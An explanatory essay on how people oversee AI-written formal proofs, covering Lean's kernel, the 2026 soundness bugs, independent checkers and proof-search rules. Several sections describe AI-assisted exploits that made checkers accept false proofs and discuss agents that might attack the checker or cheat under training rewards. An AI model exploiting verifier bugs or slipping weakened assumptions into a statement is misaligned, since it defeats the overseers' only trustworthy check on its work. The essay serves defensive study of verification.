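# Supervising AI systems that produce formal proofs of safety properties

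## Safety properties, formal proofs and what a supervisor has to check

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or controller behaves as its designers require. A computer checks the proof, which covers every possible input and order of events, whereas a test covers only the runs somebody tried. For decades specialists wrote these proofs slowly by hand. AI systems now write them too, often along with the code being verified, and some of the proofs run to millions of lines, which nobody reads. The supervisor, meaning whoever decides whether to rely on the result, needs to know what the computer has checked and what a person still has to check.

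### A guard for a purchasing agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies from a fixed budget. The agent can't spend the money directly. Instead, it sends each request, an amount x, to a short program called the guard, which stores the current balance b. If x ≤ b, the guard pays and the balance becomes b − x. Otherwise the guard refuses and b stays the same. All the numbers are integers. The company wants to know that, starting from b ≥ 0, no sequence of requests can make the balance negative.

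This requirement is a safety property: a claim that some stated bad event never happens in any run of the system. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, set such claims apart from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states σ, write σᵢ for its first i states, and treat a property P as the set of runs that it allows. P is a safety property if and only if

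for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that, for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ is also outside P.

A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. If the balance stands at −5 after the seventh request, the record up to that request refutes the company's claim, even if a refund arrives later. "The order for paper eventually goes through" is a liveness property, and no finite record can refute it, because the order might still go through later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the program stops with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it stops".

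A safety property is much narrower than the everyday idea of safety, which is that a system is unlikely to hurt anybody. The guard's property holds even if the agent spends the whole budget on useless or illegal purchases. It also holds if the guard refuses every request, because a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, as noted in the newsletter Computer Things.

The same limit applies to large projects. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a theorem about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem specifies which outputs are legal but doesn't require the system to print anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that anyone can check whether it prints by running xv6 in an emulator and typing the command.

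### From a requirement to a checked proof

A formal statement, or specification, is the property with its definitions and assumptions, in a logical language that a machine can process. In Lean, one such language, the guard and its property take a few lines:

```
def pay (b x : Int) : Int := if x ≤ b then b - x else b

theorem never_negative (b : Int) (xs : List Int) (h : 0 ≤ b) :
    0 ≤ xs.foldl pay b
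```

Here `pay` is the guard's rule, `h` is the assumption about the starting balance, and `xs.foldl pay b` is the balance after the guard has handled every request in the list `xs`, in order. The theorem is only about the final balance, but it covers every list, so it also rules out a negative balance partway through one. If the balance did dip below zero, the requests up to that point would form a shorter list with a negative final balance.

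People or programs use a proof assistant to build such proofs, and the software checks them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used examples. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, traces proof assistants back to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn built in 1967. Lean is also a programming language, so a program and the theorem about it can be in the same file.

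The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks every inference and alone decides whether to accept a proof. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Leo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, says that Lean is a big piece of code but that a user who wants to trust a proved result needs to trust only the kernel. The editor, the search tools and any AI that suggests steps are outside the kernel. Their errors can waste a lot of time, but they cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

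A proof step replaces a goal with subgoals whose proofs are meant to establish the goal. For example, induction on the list of requests replaces a claim about all lists with a claim about the empty list and a claim about adding one more request. A step is sound if the goal must be true whenever all the subgoals are true. Replacing "every list" with "every list of at most ten requests" would also give an easier subgoal, but that step is unsound because the eleventh request might overdraw the account.

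A solver is a program that automatically decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. SAT solvers handle formulas built from true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers add arithmetic and other theories. To check the guard's paying branch, one asks an SMT solver to find integers b and x with b ≥ 0, x ≤ b and b − x < 0, and it finds that none exist. Many program verifiers turn a program into questions of this kind. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, objects that a result of only pass or fail gives an AI system no guidance, and prefers tools that show the current goal after each step.

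An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. It therefore always holds, because there is no step at which it could first fail. Finding one can take some thought. Lamport gave the example of a buffer between a producer that adds messages and a consumer that removes them. He wanted to show that the number of messages never drops below zero or exceeds the capacity. The steps cannot be shown to preserve that condition on its own, because the two processes test a pair of counters rather than the number of messages. To complete the proof, Lamport had to attach further conditions to points in both programs, relating the counters to the messages in the buffer.

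The guard is easier because its property, b ≥ 0, is already an invariant. It holds at the start by assumption. Suppose b ≥ 0 and a request x arrives.

- If x ≤ b, the new balance is b − x. Subtracting x from both sides of x ≤ b gives 0 ≤ b − x.
- If x > b, the guard refuses and the new balance is b, which was at least 0 already.

Each request therefore preserves b ≥ 0, and by induction on the length of the list, the balance is never negative. The proof does not depend on where the requests come from, so it holds even if the agent is confused, hostile or far cleverer than whoever wrote the guard.

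### Why supervision became a question

For most of the field's history, proofs were scarce. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the proof would fill about 3,500 A4 pages. It covers 7,500 of the C lines and excludes the boot code and the assembly code. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. He argues that for most systems the bugs cost less than the proof that would have removed them.

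Paraskevopoulou works on CertiRocq, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. She had once tried to prove one of its transformations correct by hand, but set the proof aside because it was taking too long. In February 2026 she gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and pointed it to her earlier proof about a related transformation. In about four days it produced about 7,800 lines of proof that Rocq accepted. Her proof about the related transformation was of similar length and had taken her several months. She told the agent which part to work on next and explained the reasoning in plain language when it got stuck, but she wrote none of the proof code herself.

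The xv6 project is the nearest counterpart to seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who also used Claude Code, went from an idea to a finished theorem in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. That is roughly 240 lines of proof for each line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4. Part of the difference comes from the task, because the xv6 proof covers the compiled bytes running on a detailed model of the processor, along with several user programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich write that they do not have to inspect the proofs, because Rocq checks them. However, they designed the framework and the intermediate specifications, and their prompts to the agents add up to about three times the text of their paper.

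Larger proofs followed within weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports their total length, which is 900 times that of the seL4 proof.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) revisits a 1979 paper in which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable because many people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. Proofs about programs are long and dull and get no such readers, so on this view they cannot earn the same trust. The later success of proof assistants weakens the argument for logical errors, since a kernel finds those better than any reader does. But readers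 also notice when a theorem is not worth having, which a kernel cannot do.

Twenty person-years of labour on a proof were some evidence that the theorem was worth proving, but a few days of machine time are much weaker evidence. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recalls that people who heard that seL4 was "formally verified" assumed that its authors had not proved something trivial, because their reputations depended on the work. Such projects were also extensively peer reviewed, and other researchers found bugs as they built on them. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand.

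### People read the statement, a machine checks the proof

In response, several writers now propose splitting the work between people, who read the formal statement, and a machine, which checks the proof. Nobody then needs to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it. Some advocates call this formal oversight. Von Hippel's *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* takes the term "scalable formal oversight" from Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono and uses it for a family of ideas that includes the 2024 "guaranteed safe AI" framework. His letter *Proofs, Not Prayers* describes the basic procedure, which is to ask the AI for a program and a proof that the program has the required properties, then check the proof with a theorem prover.

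Much of the appeal of this approach is that it assumes little about the AI, since a valid proof is valid even if its author is careless or malicious. Kleppmann points out that if a language model hallucinates nonsense, the checker will reject it and make the model try again. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) adds that proofs and invariants suit language models particularly well because they are hard to come up with and easy for a machine to check. Kleppmann expects that people will eventually stop looking at AI-written code, as they have stopped looking at the machine code that compilers produce. De Moura argues that the checker must be independent of the AI and that no single vendor should supply both.

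In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) illustrates the division of labour with Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof takes hundreds of pages and is beyond most people, but the statement is short: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If a Lean proof exists, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses this, which means understanding the statement, its definitions and the assumptions.

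For example, de Moura describes an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison in which Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original at every compression level. The theorem fits in three lines. One condition is that the data be smaller than 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes, about a gigabyte. Nobody had asked for that limit. Claude picked it because it was enough to finish the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. A supervisor who reads the three lines can see the limit without opening the proof and ask whether anyone will ever compress a larger file.

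Kallel and El Louadi measured how much reading the division saves. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI-found results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof in Lean. The proofs total 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The ratio may not hold for software, where a full specification can be long. The statements can also be hard to check. Their files contain 218 custom definitions where they might have used the standard ones from Lean's shared library, and a reader has to compare each with its usual meaning. One statement is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's reading for the right person and days of work for a specialist who has to certify that it means what it should. They conclude that the shortage is now of qualified readers rather than proofs.

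Kleppmann is more optimistic. He agrees that the challenge moves to the specification and that reading and writing one takes expertise, but he counts the change as progress because doing so is vastly quicker than writing the proof by hand. Both positions can be right, because the work per theorem falls sharply while the number of theorems rises.

Advocates also disagree about how much the method can cover. Miranda suspects that most of what people care about, including love, can in principle be expressed in mathematics. Von Hippel is more modest and lists three weak points. Code can satisfy every specified safety property and still be dangerous in a way that nobody specified or could specify. A capable enough AI might attack the verifier. And many of the things people fear from AI are not programs; he concedes in his letter that the method will not stop a model from teaching someone how to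 make a chemical weapon. Von Hippel's view is the safer one on present evidence, because every success so far concerns a program or theorem that had a precise description to start from. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which system somebody has proved. For the guard, that means claiming only that its balance never goes negative, not that the agent spends the money well.

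Even when people read the statement and a machine checks the proof, four things can go wrong. The checker may have a bug and accept a proof of something false. A proof step may be unreliable, meaning that nothing trusted has checked its soundness, as when an AI leaves a placeholder instead of an argument. The statement may differ from what people meant, so that even a correct proof establishes the wrong thing. And the model of the system may leave out something real, such as a second copy of the guard that reads the same balance at the same moment.

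## The proof checker and the reasons to trust it

A proof checker is useful here only if it is reliable when the proof's author is untrusted. A proving agent is an AI system that writes proofs, and often the code and formal statements too. It may be careless, or may have learned in training to get proofs accepted by any means. Builders of proof assistants faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s, when the untrusted proofs came from search programs they had written to save themselves tedious work. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle still use designs from that period.

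### How a kernel limits what a bad author can do

Robin Milner's proof assistant LCF made theorems a protected kind of data. Milner designed the programming language ML for the purpose, as Paulson (2026) recalls in *Why is it all in the kernel?* ML lets a programmer declare an abstract type, whose values only a fixed set of functions can construct. In LCF the type is `thm`, for theorems, and the functions are the rules of inference. A cut-down version looks like this:

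```
type thm
val assume : formula -> thm       (* gives p ⊢ p: p follows from p *)
val mp     : thm -> thm -> thm    (* from ⊢ p → q and ⊢ p, gives ⊢ q *)
```

Suppose a search program is trying to prove the theorem q. It has to call `mp` with the theorems p → q and p, which it can only have got from earlier calls. If it supplies anything else, `mp` reports an error. If it tries to construct the theorem q directly, the ML compiler rejects the code. The program can guess, use a neural network or pick rules at random, and every theorem it produces still comes from legal inferences. Only the functions inside the protected type, which make up the kernel, have to be correct.

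An LCF-style system need not record its inferences. But under the de Bruijn criterion, named after the builder of Automath, a proof assistant should write out each proof in full so that a simple independent program can recheck it. Lean does this. In Lean, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type, called a proof term.

The guard's paying branch shows what checking a proof term involves. The goal is 0 ≤ b − x, and h is a proof of x ≤ b. Lean's library has a lemma that for all integers n and m, if m ≤ n then 0 ≤ n − m. The proof term applies this lemma to b, x and h. The kernel substitutes b for n and x for m, so the lemma requires a proof of x ≤ b. The kernel then computes the type of h, which is x ≤ b as required, and accepts the whole term as a proof of the goal. If h were a proof of b ≤ x, the types would differ and the kernel would reject the term. The check does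 not depend on how the lemma was chosen.

Full records take up a lot of space. The record for a November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, fills 61.6 gigabytes once unpacked. Paulson, who works on Isabelle, thinks proof objects are unnecessary and compares keeping them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, notes that proof terms let the kernel run in its own process, away from any code the proof's author wrote, which matters more when that author may be hostile.

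### What the kernel's verdict depends on

The usual argument is short. The kernel accepted the proof, and the kernel accepts only what the rules of the logic allow, so the theorem follows from the axioms. The argument is valid, but it needs more than a correct kernel. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what it says, and for Lean it includes:

- the logic, a version of the calculus of inductive constructions, with three standard axioms (propositions that imply each other are equal; a proof may pick an element from any non-empty type; grouping related items together makes them equal)
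- the official kernel, a C++ program
- the compiler that built the kernel, the runtime that manages its memory and the library that does its arithmetic on very large numbers, together with the operating system and the processor
- the parsers and file formats that carry a proof to the kernel, and the display that tells the user what it accepted
- the formal statement and every definition it uses.

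Two opposite reactions to this list are common among mathematicians, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes both. Some people think a paper that comes with Lean code must be correct. Others reply that Lean has had a soundness bug and AIs cheat, so a Lean check is weak evidence that the paper is correct. The guide argues that the truth is subtler than either view, and the record of 2026 supports this, because some parts of the trusted base did better than others.

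### Whether the logic could be inconsistent

A flaw in the logic would be the worst kind, since every checker that followed the rules correctly would reproduce it. No proof can rule one out absolutely, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians can instead compare Lean with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which most mathematicians already rely on.

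Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, discusses a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Werner translated ZFC into the calculus of inductive constructions, and a version of that calculus back into ZFC with extra axioms. These axioms assert that inaccessible cardinals exist, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove there are any. Hales says these translations give mathematicians "some reassurance" that they can carry their results between the two systems in either direction.

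In 2019 Mario Carneiro built a set-theoretic model of Lean's version of dependent type theory. Together with earlier work, this shows that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if, for every natural number n, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

Knowing that two systems are either both consistent or both inconsistent is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because they can still disagree about plain facts of arithmetic. ZFC and "ZFC plus the claim that ZFC is inconsistent" are related in this way, yet the second proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) gave a stronger guarantee for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. They showed that Lean proves such a statement exactly when ZFC with the extra cardinals proves it. Most safety properties of programs are statements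 of this kind, because one can code each finite run as a number and say that no number codes a run containing the bad event.

The logic is therefore the best-supported part of the trusted base. The faults that people published in 2026 were in programs.

### The bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. People usually demonstrate one by proving `False`, a proposition that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. Rocq's developers keep a public list of such bugs. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, attributes them to complications from the many interacting features in Rocq's kernel, and Paulson adds that several involved pattern matching with recursive functions. Lean's designers chose simpler foundations partly to avoid this, and nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history.

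Lean 4's kernel also had few reported bugs until AI models became good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in the Lean kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. The July release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), credit Patrick Hulin with finding a kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit that bug only by running hostile code in the kernel's own process, where simpler attacks already worked.

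The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance, that contained no placeholders. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

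De Moura's postmortem traces the double failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel did not check part of one kind of data-type declaration. Nanoda did check that part, but the old copy lacked a different check, and Kumar's proof used both gaps. Jeremy Chen had already reported the gap in nanoda, and it had been fixed a week before Gopinathan filed his report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

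One of the two practitioners in the bet *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (discussed below) says that Kumar published the "disproof" as a cheeky part of his company's launch, and that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

The Lean FRO then searched for more bugs with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI and an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists the fixes made by 21 August. Several were to the kernel, including one for a fault that an OpenAI agent had turned into two different working exploits. The same release repaired a memory error in Lean's runtime and replaced an old version of the large-number library that could return wrong results in rare cases. Both of these faults were outside the kernel's own code but could make the kernel accept something false. De Moura published a second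 postmortem on 24 August, covering the whole bug hunt.

A fault further from the kernel can mislead a user just as badly. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) showed a few nonsensical lines that Lean's editor marked as proved. The cause was a bug in a low-level function that cuts up text, and the kernel's reasoning was sound. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug while trying out an AI tool for code review.

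### Rechecking a proof away from its author

A Lean file may contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean reads the file. Mathematicians use them to add notation and automation, but a malicious one can change what the rest of the file means, or write to the disk and tamper with Lean itself. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide in the official Lean Language Reference, therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and recommends stronger checks for the malicious ones. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

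One suggestion after the Collatz episode was to restrict metaprograms. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly or alter memory without using a metaprogram. The kernel has to reject bad input by itself, wherever the input comes from.

The remedy is to separate the author's code from the check. Lean processes the file inside a sandbox, which restricts what a running program can reach, and exports the finished proof terms as plain data. A kernel in a fresh process then checks the data, which contains no runnable code. Since October, a single command has done all this. A stricter setting also runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

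Exporting a proof does not protect against every bug. The Lean Language Reference notes that some of the summer's soundness bugs need hostile code running alongside the kernel, while others still work after export. The Collatz bug still worked after export, even when the proof was checked with comparator, Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs. The defence against such bugs is to check the proof with a second kernel that does not have them.

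### When a second checker helps

Let A and B be the events that two checkers accept a particular false proof. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A).

Suppose checkers A and B each miss one false proof in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a million. If half of the false proofs that get past A also get past B, together they miss one in two thousand, so adding B only halves the risk.

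The faults of 2026 show both patterns:

| Fault in Lean's official checker | What happened with other checkers |
| --- | --- |
| Unchecked part of a data-type declaration (the Collatz bug) | lean4lean had the same bug; nanoda did not, but its old version had another |
| Faulty test of whether a term is a proposition | nanoda also accepted the false proof; the developers believe lean4lean would not |
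| Stored answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | nanoda rejected both exploits |
| Memory error in Lean's runtime | nanoda, which does not use that runtime, was unaffected |

Lean4lean, Carneiro's checker, had the Collatz bug because he had ported its treatment of data types from the official kernel, so the two shared code, or nearly did. Nanoda's trouble with propositions is harder to guard against, since Bailey wrote that checker separately and in another language. One likely reason for it is that the checkers share ideas. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one of the bettors complains that nobody has written down Lean's exact type theory, so in practice it is defined by whatever the kernel accepts. Anyone who writes a second kernel must then learn the rules from the first, and may copy its mistakes.

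Developers of new checkers seem aware of this. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of test results, now covers 36 checkers. The entry for one of them, Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, stresses that its developer wrote it from scratch and did not start from nanoda. The checker also recomputes some facts in the export file instead of trusting them.

Paulson doubted that independent checking was worth the trouble. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every further bug that Selsam's search had found up to then. Nanoda missed the August bug with propositions, but by then it had rejected several exploits that the official kernel accepted. Paulson's objection has therefore lost most of its force, although these exploits were test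 cases from people hunting for bugs, and a disagreement between checkers has yet to expose a false proof that somebody believed.

The formula also assumes that false proofs turn up by accident. Someone looking for holes can exploit two of them in one file, as Kumar did, and then having unrelated bugs in the checkers no longer multiplies the assurance. The attacker needs one usable bug in each checker, all unpatched at the same time and all exploitable by a single proof. Each independent kernel makes this harder, and prompt updates shorten the time available. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz file, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) urges people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda along with Lean.

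### Kernels with proofs of their own

Breitner wanted a checker whose acceptance of a proof he could trust even if it still had undiscovered bugs. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that, for each proof it checked, it justified every step in a simpler system of set theory. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow and he abandoned it.

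One surviving by-product is Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds any Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt version follows the right rules. It catches both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. Its approach is close to what Paulson recommends. He argues that Lean and Rocq put too much into the kernel by building in data types and recursion, whereas Isabelle and the HOL systems construct these from a few basic principles, so that errors in the constructions cannot produce a contradiction.

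Breitner's next attempt was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a proof, also in Lean, that it is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof interprets Lean in set theory, following Carneiro's model. Write [t] for the set that interprets a type t, and [e] for the object that interprets a term e. The interpretation has to satisfy

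if e has type t, then [e] ∈ [t],

and it makes [False] the empty set. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has such an interpretation. If con-leche ever accepted a proof e of `False`, then [e] would be a member of the empty set, which has no members.

This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, including any that nobody has thought to test for. It does not make checking slower. On the whole of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

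Several things remain in the trusted base. The proof assumes that the set theory in which it builds the interpretation is consistent. The consistency theorem is a formal statement, so someone has to read it and agree that it expresses the right property. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let through an invalid proof about con-leche. Checking with other kernels can reduce this risk, and in the Arena's results, kiota accepts con-leche's own exported code.

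Con-leche also depends on a correct compiler and runtime, and the August fixes showed that Lean's runtime could be at fault. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. With Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, he proved that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two kernels run on different compilers and runtimes, so the same compiler or runtime bug is very unlikely to affect both. However, con-ron takes its algorithm and consistency argument from con-leche, so a mistake in the consistency theorem would affect both kernels. This is a good reason to keep running nanoda and the official kernel as well.

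Candle, which Kumar co-authored, is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with an especially small kernel. Paulson recommends Candle as the ultimate choice for anyone whose main concern is soundness.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Several proof checkers finished checking it within a day, far faster than a person could read it.

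As results came in, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The official kernel accepted all 175,187 compiled modules, and the theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full export after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads. Con-leche accepted its 1,468,418 declarations after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean stopped at its step limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

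The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean declined the proof because it contained a kind of data type they did not support. A checker that declines a proof has not found an error, but it gives no assurance that the proof is correct. By the next day con-ron had accepted it too, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That joint statement certified the proof, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The joint statement emphasizes that the checkers worked on an inert export.

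The evidence for this theorem is about as strong as the method allows. Kernels written in different languages accepted the proof, two of them had consistency proofs, and experts had vetted the statement long before a proof existed. Most AI-written proofs about software get much less scrutiny.

Proofs may also become too large for the available computers to check. Sutherland estimates that repeating his check takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. When Anthropic asked the person who wrote Xena's guide to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims until the company lent him a computer with 96 cores. De Moura already knows of one Lean project above 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and he says that the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far. If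 only the companies that generate proofs can afford to recheck them, the checkers' independence will be worth less.

Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science. A Chinese report on his essay, 虎嗅网's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), refers to a "summer of soundness bugs" and says his deeper worry is whether people can still judge the whole chain of checking once AI both writes and verifies proofs in bulk. The bugs of 2026 give him reason to worry about that chain, but little reason to doubt the logic at its centre.

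### Whether agents attack the checker unasked

The exploits above all came from people who wanted to find bugs or had set an AI to find them. The fear behind much of the work on kernels is that an agent told to prove something difficult will find it easier to break the checker. Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky.

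Breitner is well placed to notice, but he can only report what reaches him. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, points out that AI companies reward models in training for proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. He thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the bugs it reported or found some when a model cheated during training.

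Max has bet $256 against Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and it then takes at least 48 hours to discover a flaw. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, and expects some models to exploit them, but he is betting that the exploits will be hard to hide. They tend to be brittle. For example, if the faulty declaration in the Collatz file is written as ordinary source text, Lean's front end rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Investigators can also safely inspect the exported file with any tool they like. He is less comfortable about very large files. People can audit a small file well, he writes, but a small exploit inside a very large one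 is "a completely different story", and language models can now easily produce 100 million lines.

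## Unreliable proof steps and unguided proof steps

An agent can go wrong inside a proof by taking unreliable steps or unguided ones. An unreliable step is one that no trusted person or program has checked for soundness, and a single one can make a false claim look proved. A correct kernel does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that a theorem follows from the axioms its proof uses, and an author can add an axiom wherever an argument is missing. An unguided step is valid, but the agent chose it without good reason to think it leads to a finished proof, so it can waste a lot of computing time. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the builders of proof assistants use the word "unsafe" for steps that cannot make a false claim look true.

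### Sound steps and safe steps

In symbols, a step that replaces a goal G with subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ is sound if

G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ → G.

One can also ask for the reverse,

G → G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ,

which means that a true goal never turns into a false subgoal. Isabelle's developers call a step with this second property safe, because taking it loses nothing. Their use of the word has no connection with safety properties.

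The two conditions are independent, as some steps about the purchasing guard show:

| Goal | What the step puts in its place | Sound? | Safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The balance is at least 0 and at most 500 | Two subgoals, one for each limit | Yes | Yes |
| The guard pays the request or refuses it | The guard pays the request | Yes | No |
| No list of requests overdraws the account | No list of at most ten requests overdraws it | No | Yes |
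| No request makes the balance negative | A request for 5 always leaves a balance of 7 | No | No |

Replacing "pays or refuses" with "pays" is sound, because a proof that the guard always pays also proves that it always pays or refuses. But the guard doesn't always pay, so the step turns a true goal into a false one. Restricting the goal to ten requests is unsound, because the resulting subgoal is true whenever the goal is but does not imply it.

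*The Classical Reasoner* (1997), a chapter of the Isabelle manual, defines a safe rule as one that never reduces a provable goal to an unprovable set of subgoals. In a comment in the tool's source file, *Provers/classical.ML*, Paulson calls for a safe rule's premises and conclusion to be logically equivalent. Both definitions assume that the rule is sound. The functions that register rules accept only values of the protected type `thm`, so every registered rule, safe or unsafe, is already a theorem.

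The labels control the order of the search. Isabelle's tool applies safe rules for as long as it can, and tries an unsafe one only when nothing else works. If that choice fails, the search can return to the goal and try a different rule. According to the manual, the distinction is vague. For example, splitting an assumption "P or Q" into two cases loses nothing logically, but doing so repeatedly can produce exponentially many subgoals, so the rule could arguably be called unsafe.

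Limperg and From (2023), in *Aesop*, presented a search tool for Lean that attaches numbers to the same idea. The tool's guide, *Aesop* by Limperg, illustrates them with a lemma about joining two lists: if the first list is non-empty, the joined list is non-empty. To prove that xs ++ ys is non-empty, the lemma replaces the goal with "xs is non-empty". That is sound, but it fails if xs is empty and ys is not. The user therefore registers the lemma as unsafe, with a success probability of 50%. Each goal in the search has a priority equal to the product of the probabilities of the unsafe rules that led to it,

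priority = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

so using the lemma twice in a row gives a subgoal with priority 25%. Aesop always works on the unsolved goal with the highest priority. It never revisits a goal after applying a safe rule to it.

The percentages are rough guesses by whoever registers the rule, and a bad guess only makes the search slower. If the user wrongly labelled the list lemma as safe, Aesop would always commit to proving xs non-empty and never consider ys, so it would miss some true goals, but it still could not prove a false one. According to *Zippy* (2025), Isabelle's `auto` backtracks inside ordinary recursive function calls, whereas Aesop records its search as a tree that a user can inspect to see where it got stuck.

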